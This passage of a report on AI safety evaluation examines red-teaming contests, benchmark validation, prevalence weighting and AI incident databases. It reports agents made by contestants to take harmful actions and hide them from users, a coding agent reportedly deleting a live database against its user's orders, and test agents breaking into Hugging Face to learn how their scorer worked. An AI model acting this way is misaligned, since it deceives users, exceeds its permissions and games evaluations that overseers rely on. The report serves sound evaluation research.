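Gray Swan later ran another contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others to test 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, make it hide the action from the user. None of the eight earlier benchmarks that Dziemian and colleagues examined, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, requires concealment.

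The organisers added that feature, the 41 scenarios and the harmful action in each. Contestants could find new ways to cause those harms but had no reason to look for other harms. A contest like this is therefore better at finding attack techniques that safety datasets miss than at finding new kinds of harm.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and many of the later successes may have been small variations on earlier ones. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes. The collection might have emphasised other techniques if different people had entered.

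Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers usually know less, but some may be more skilled or try for longer than the contestants did, so the results aren't a strict upper bound. They also don't measure how often people attack real systems.

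### A contest in African languages

Contests can also address the shortage of locally written tests. The data-science platform Zindi and GSMA, which represents mobile operators, ran one for African languages from 20 March to 19 April 2026. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) reports that 320 people submitted 42,329 attacks. The organisers kept 4,216 for a public benchmark, which they released on 29 July.

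tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* puts the number of languages at eight, but Zindi counts 18, along with mixtures of languages. The eight are the most common ones listed in GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, and they account for 95% of the tests. Swahili alone has 33.4%, or about 1,400 tests. The other ten languages and the remaining mixtures share about 210, or roughly 20 each. If a model failed on 10% of 20 tests, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The benchmark is large enough to measure safety in Swahili but can give only a rough warning about the less common languages.

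The tests span 16 categories of risk, including unsafe medical advice (7.7%) and misinformation (9.3%). As tech.africa points out, the organisers have published no failure rates for any model. The benchmark fills a gap in the available tests, but it doesn't yet show how much less safe models are in these languages.

### How validation shrinks a collection

All three contests produced benchmarks much smaller than the number of attempts.

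| Contest | Attempts or submissions | Judged successful | Kept for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent red-teaming, 2025 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 4,700 |
| Indirect prompt injection, 2026 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 2,679 |
| African languages, 2026 | 42,329 | Not published | 4,216 |

The organisers of the African contest first removed submissions that were incomplete or in unsupported languages. Software then compared the meanings of the remaining attacks and removed near-copies, including versions of the organisers' sample attack. Language models scored each remaining attack out of 20 for validity, evidence of failure, correct classification and cultural detail. Finally, the organisers reran the attacks and kept those that reliably produced the same harmful behaviour.

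About 90% of the submissions were removed. Zindi says thousands of these were duplicates but gives no count for each step, so 90% is not necessarily the share that were bad. Two people who independently found the same weakness would have supplied only one test, even though the repetition suggests that the weakness is easy to find.

Requiring an attack to work reliably also excludes some dangerous attacks from the benchmark. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time and the organisers keep it only if it succeeds three times in a row. It has a 2.7% chance of being kept, but an attacker with ten tries would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators could keep such attacks and record how often each one works.

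The grading models may also have been less accurate in some languages, as the judge in the exercise by Vij and colleagues was. If they were worse at Akan than at Swahili, they could have rejected more good tests in Akan.

The organisers of the two Gray Swan contests limited how many attacks they kept for each pairing of model and scenario, which affected the size of the benchmark. In 2025 the limit was five. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, they could keep at most 4,840 attacks, and they kept 4,700, so the number kept is a poor measure of how many good attacks contestants found. In 2026 the limit was nine, for a maximum of 4,797, but the organisers kept only 56% of that number because contestants had found fewer than nine successful attacks for many pairings.

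Limits like these keep an easy target from dominating the benchmark, but they also remove information about which attacks were common. Every attack in the 2025 benchmark had already worked on at least one model, so a high success rate on it shows that strong attacks exist but doesn't measure how often an ordinary attack would work.

Prizes affect which attacks people submit, even before validation. The 2025 contest paid for the number of successes, speed and being first, which encourages people to find one trick and reuse it. The researchers found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across at least five scenarios and two models. The African contest gave diversity 20% of the final score, so its contestants had more reason to vary their methods. But contests that pay for attacks will not produce many cases like the cook with the nut allergy, who was not trying to make the assistant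 fail.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Evaluators who find a new harm still have to decide how much it matters. One way is to weight the failure rate by prevalence, which is how often people make that kind of request. Yu and colleagues use this formula:

*expected frequency of failure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence*

They took refusal rates from AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat. For Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, their figures give these results:

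| Type of request | Share not refused | Share of real requests | Expected failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 17.4% | 5.93% | About 10,300 |
| Violence or extremism | 15.3% | 0.79% | About 1,200 |
| Hate or toxicity | 6.7% | 0.14% | About 94 |
| Self-harm | 0% | 0.05% | 0 |

The model scores similarly on the benchmark for sexual content and violence, but in real use it would produce about 8.5 times as many failures for sexual content as for violence because people request sexual content more often.

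The two numbers in the formula should describe the same kind of request, but they may not here. Many requests for sexual content in WildChat may be milder than the benchmark's items, and a model could respond to them differently. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they are interested in the general pattern, not precise estimates. Contest success rates would suit the formula even less, because ordinary users don't write requests the way people competing for prizes do.

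An untested harm can matter more than a tested one, depending on how common each is and how often the assistant fails. Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a year. One in 1,000 involves a harm that its developer tests for, and the assistant fails in 1% of those, or 100 conversations. One in 10,000 involves a harm that nobody tests for, and it fails in 40% of those, or 400 conversations.

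| | Tested harm | Untested harm |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations involving the harm | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 40% |
| Failures | 100 | 400 |

The untested harm comes up one tenth as often as the tested one but causes four times as many failures. The developer would report a failure rate of 1%, while the rate for both harms together is about 4.5% (500 ÷ 11,000). Halving the failure rate for the untested harm would prevent 200 failures, compared with 50 for the tested harm.

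Severity can reverse this. If each failure on the tested harm did ten times as much damage, its 100 failures would outweigh the other 400. To illustrate severity, Yu and colleagues make a rough estimate of copyright costs, around $10,000 a year for a service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests. They multiply the number of requests per year by the share that are jailbreaks, the share of those that succeed, the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, and a typical court award of about $31,600.

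This probably understates the expected cost, because a few enormous awards pull the average far above the typical award. The paper's figures suggest awards roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If so, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, and the expected cost would be over $100,000. For rare but severe harms, the result can depend more on how the evaluator handles extreme cases than on the benchmark score.

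The prevalence of a harm is also difficult to measure when nobody is looking for it. In the example with 10 million conversations, suppose the developer's flagging software catches 90% of the 100 failures on the tested harm, because the developer designed it with that harm in mind, but only 10% of the 400 failures on the untested one. The software would flag 90 failures of the first kind and 40 of the second. If half of the people who encountered the untested harm were using temporary chats that the developer didn't keep, the second number would fall to 20. A developer who set priorities from these counts would work on the smaller problem first. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would help correct for failures that the software misses, but not for conversations that weren't stored.

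## Reports of incidents

Chat logs show what people typed and what a model replied, but rarely what happened next. If a recipe assistant suggested a walnut cake to a cook with a nut allergy, the log would include the recipe but not the cook's trip to hospital. Incident reports start from the harm, so they can include people who never used the system and failures that nobody provoked. Evaluators can compare these cases with a dataset's items to find harms the dataset doesn't cover.

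### How people build a collection

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit news articles and other documents about a harm. Volunteer editors review these reports and group those about the same event into one incident, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). Editors or researchers can then code each incident by type of harm and cause.

By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the collection's 5,866 submissions, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most of these contributors send in articles they happen to come across, so the collection partly reflects what about a hundred people read.

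For the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first may create a second entry for the same event.

Duplicates and general articles can inflate the monitor's counts considerably. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles on the subject.

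*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection that covers AI agents and has stricter merging rules. A search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, found 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needs a working source and a supporting quotation. A campaign counts as one record however many victims it has, so the planted instruction that affected 30 shops would count once.

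Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all. The second reviewer could see the first person's choices, so the team reports no measure of agreement between the two.

### Size and growth

The AI Incident Database had 869 incidents and 4,406 reports in January 2025, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. By March 2026 it had 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. The number of incidents grew by 57% in those 14 months, but the number of reports grew by only 25%. The 497 added incidents averaged at most 2.2 reports each, compared with 5.1 for the earlier ones. The press may now cover each incident less, or editors may not yet have added later articles about recent incidents.

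The database's own blog has more recent figures. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026. Atherton (2026) counts 148 for May to July, ending at number 1618. This 37% increase doesn't show that harm rose by the same amount, because editors also add older events. The later batch included a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo, for example.

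*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index report for totals of 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of about 55% each year. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the AI Index series up to 2024, lists the AI Incident Database as the source, so these figures don't independently confirm the database's growth. Our World in Data also warns that totals for past years can change.

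The OECD monitor is much larger. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, and the OECD website later showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined.

### Comparing incidents with a dataset

Evaluators compare a dataset with a collection of incidents by describing both using the same fields and looking for combinations that appear only among the incidents. Kumar and colleagues did this with InjecAgent and found that its cases correspond to three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Every case begins with an instruction that an attacker has planted.

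The registry also has 92 records of failures with no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. InjecAgent contains nothing like this. To test for such failures, designers would need to give agents ordinary tasks and vary the workload, the permissions and the opportunities to recover from a mistake.

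The finding that every InjecAgent case has an attacker is stronger than the finding about kinds of system. The second finding depends on judgement, because all the cases run in one generic test framework and Kumar and colleagues had to decide which real products its simulated tools most resemble. InjecAgent's designers set out to test only indirect prompt injection, so the lack of cases without an attacker matters mainly to evaluators who rely on InjecAgent as a general test of agent safety.

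Agents can also cause harm during testing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July had broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked. A dataset of harmful requests would miss this harm because nobody requested the break-in. A model that refuses every request to hack a company could still hack one while working on a permitted task.

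### What went wrong in 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of generative AI incidents. It covers 499 incidents in which a system that produces text, images, audio or video was at fault, drawn from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two collections that people review by hand. The study leaves out the OECD monitor because software curates it.

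Two researchers trained together on 10% of the cases, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement. They labeled each incident with up to two harms and every failure mode that applied, meaning the technical or human problems behind the harm. When a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the researchers coded the case as if the decision had been wrong.

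The final scheme has 14 failure modes and 41 harms, which are grouped into 12 categories. Harms to autonomy were the most common category, and many of these involved deepfakes that impersonated someone. The table lists the seven most relevant failure modes.

| Failure mode | Incidents out of 499 |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI | 80 |
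| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 56 |
| Output that breaks the norms of its setting | 36 |
| Weakness against adversarial prompts | 19 |
| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 |

The last two rows come closest to a safety bypass. Because one incident can have both codes, together they cover between 19 and 32 incidents, or about 4% to 6%.

This range probably misses some bypasses. A news report about a fraudulent video may not explain how the fraudster made it, so some of the 198 cases of malicious use could involve an unrecorded bypass. But malicious users often don't need a bypass. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it used an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion, which people can run without a company's filters.

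Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Harms to autonomy affected people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, which found that most harmed the user. They attribute the difference to generative AI, but the earlier study used language models to classify its incidents, so the methods may explain part of it.

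Only 219 of the 499 incidents (44%) involved systems that produced text alone, and hallucination was a common failure among these. In several cases, AI-generated falsehoods ended up in court. A lawyer who asks for relevant precedents isn't making a harmful request, so a dataset of requests that a model should refuse would not include it. Evaluators would need to test whether the cases the model cites exist.

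### Misuse and unreliable output in 133 incidents

Huwyler also concludes that research pays too much attention to adversarial attacks, but he describes the evidence inconsistently. In describing his method, he writes that unreliable outputs and biases were the most common failures among his 133 incidents. In his results, however, misuse accounts for 81 cases (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and the supply chain for seven (5%), which leaves nine for the other six domains, including bias.

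Unreliable outputs therefore outnumbered cases in the domain Huwyler calls "adversarial" by at least four to one. Bias can't have been among the two most common failures, and Huwyler suggests that few bias cases appear because organisations don't disclose them.

His figures also can't show how common safety bypasses are, because his misuse total includes deepfakes and disinformation.

### Incidents involving children

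*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 1,331 incidents in which a person under 18 was harmed or plausibly could have been. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Each incident has one code for harm to an individual, one for harm to a wider population and one for the main failure.

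Harms to dignity and identity were the largest individual category, with 475 incidents, including 316 of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation. Psychological harms, including compulsive use and self-harm, followed with 409. The researchers sorted the failures into four groups.

| Family of failures | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How organisations deploy, design or govern the system | 779 | 59% |
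| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour and technical faults | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and handling of data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues argue that testing a model can't, by itself, predict the most commonly reported harms to children. Three of their cases show why. At a school in Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of classmates who had never used it. In the United States, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A test that grades one reply at a time could miss such a case. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector made an ordinary mistake, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police acted.

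The Baltimore case supports the argument best, because testing the detector alone would reveal its error rate but not the armed response. Other cases support it less well. A Snapchat chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which the researchers classify as a deployment failure, not a model defect. Testers could have found this problem by telling the model that the user was 13 and asking about those topics. If existing datasets lack such items, designers can add them.

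The coding rules also favour the argument. Each incident gets only one failure code, for the problem most directly linked to the harm, so the 15% for technical faults leaves out incidents in which a model fault contributed to a deployment failure.

Two coders labelled the incidents independently, and the researchers measured agreement on 150 of them using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Alpha was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, and the researchers call their findings about failures provisional. The coders had most trouble distinguishing violations of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. The two categories in each pair belong to the same family, so the family totals are probably more reliable than 0.67 suggests.

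The sources are a bigger concern. The OECD monitor supplied 86% of the incidents. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates, but the way the monitor splits stories makes duplicates hard to catch. Many of the systems, including the weapons detector and video recommendation software, are not language models. The study gives no separate result for language models, so the 59% may not apply to chatbots.

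### Turning incidents into test items

Some incidents can still become useful test items. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) began with five guides to the risks AI poses to children, from the American Psychological Association and two other organisations. She then found 90 relevant incidents in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. She derived six categories from the guides and incidents: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships.

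Most of the incidents fit categories the experts had already named. According to Kong, this is because reported incidents tend to be extreme. In this study, incidents were more useful for suggesting realistic requests than for finding new kinds of harm.

Kong built tests for education only. She gave a small language model the titles and descriptions of 13 incidents and had it write five harmful requests that a student might have made in each. The model also wrote 65 safe prompts to compare with the 65 unsafe ones. Kong then tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of models for filtering unsafe text.

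The filters caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe prompts. Their overall accuracy was 67% to 72%, which implies they flagged roughly one in ten of the safe prompts. With 65 unsafe prompts, the margin of error for the catch rate is about 12 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because five prompts from one incident are likely to resemble each other.

It is also debatable whether the filters should have caught these prompts, since 37 of the 65 concern cheating, which a school may want to block but a general-purpose filter may ignore. Kong acknowledges that the definition of unsafe content is vague and recommends involving teachers.

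Her method and the argument by Jiao and colleagues concern different harms. A request for exam answers fits in a single prompt, so evaluators can easily turn an incident of cheating into a test. An incident in which someone grows attached to a chatbot over months is harder to convert, because evaluators would need to simulate conversations across many sessions and use a grader that reads all of them.

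### What press coverage leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between an incident and its entry in a public database: someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it, and the report must then reach the database and meet its definition of an incident. Small differences in how often incidents pass each step compound. If 90% of shocking chatbot replies passed each step, compared with 50% of unfair credit decisions, about 53% of the replies would reach the database (0.9⁶) but only 1.6% of the credit decisions (0.5⁶). The replies would seem about 34 times as common even if both happened equally often.

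News coverage also favours some companies and places. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Submitters and reviewers also classify incidents differently, so *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of the databases.

Press attention can distort trends in reported incidents in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that growing interest in AI leads to more reports, which makes incidents seem to rise with use. As AI becomes routine, however, journalists may stop covering familiar failures. The paper suggests that this second effect is much stronger. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could mean that AI causes fewer problems relative to its use or that problems are less newsworthy.

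Mengesha and colleagues reply that comparing two periods cancels out any bias that stays the same. This would correct for a constant shortage of reports in Welsh, but not for a doubling of press interest between the periods.

Harms that build up slowly are harder to find in incident reports. Li and colleagues note that both of their sources define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of critical thinking would not appear in either. Jiao and colleagues say the same of emotional dependence, which develops in private. For such harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Li and colleagues hope for better evidence from a confidential reporting system that MITRE is developing, since companies have little reason to publicise their own failures.

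These biases matter less when evaluators only want to find gaps. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen, and if a dataset has no items for that harm, it has a gap even if the case is unusual. But the absence of a harm from incident records doesn't show that it never happens, because it may have gone unreported.

### Why counts are not rates

Evaluators also need rates to decide which gaps to fill first, but an incident count doesn't show how many times people used the system without harm. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, for instance, 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted (24%) involved real harm. This share doesn't measure the chance that an agent will cause harm, because many of the other records are demonstrations by security researchers. It also depends on the sources included, rising to 40% without the ten largest.

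Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, so it serves a similar purpose to prevalence when weighting benchmark failures. Their main example is US conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm.

OpenAI had said about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to estimates of US users of all chatbots. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbots' replies were inadequate.

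| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with an inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an inadequate response | 60% | 33% |

The estimated share of inadequate responses fell by nearly half, which suggests that each conversation had become safer, although the estimated number of such responses rose by two thirds. The incident count rose sixfold, so someone who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

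However, the evidence for this improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's own measurements. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that every other company's chatbot improved in the same way, including companion apps popular with teenagers. They acknowledge this weakness and rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed for errors in the estimates, they found a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. In the remaining 32% of cases, the trend was too small to classify.

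The method works worst for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts usually go unreported. Likewise, even a complete list of successful jailbreaks would not show how often jailbreaks succeed unless developers also published the number of attempts.
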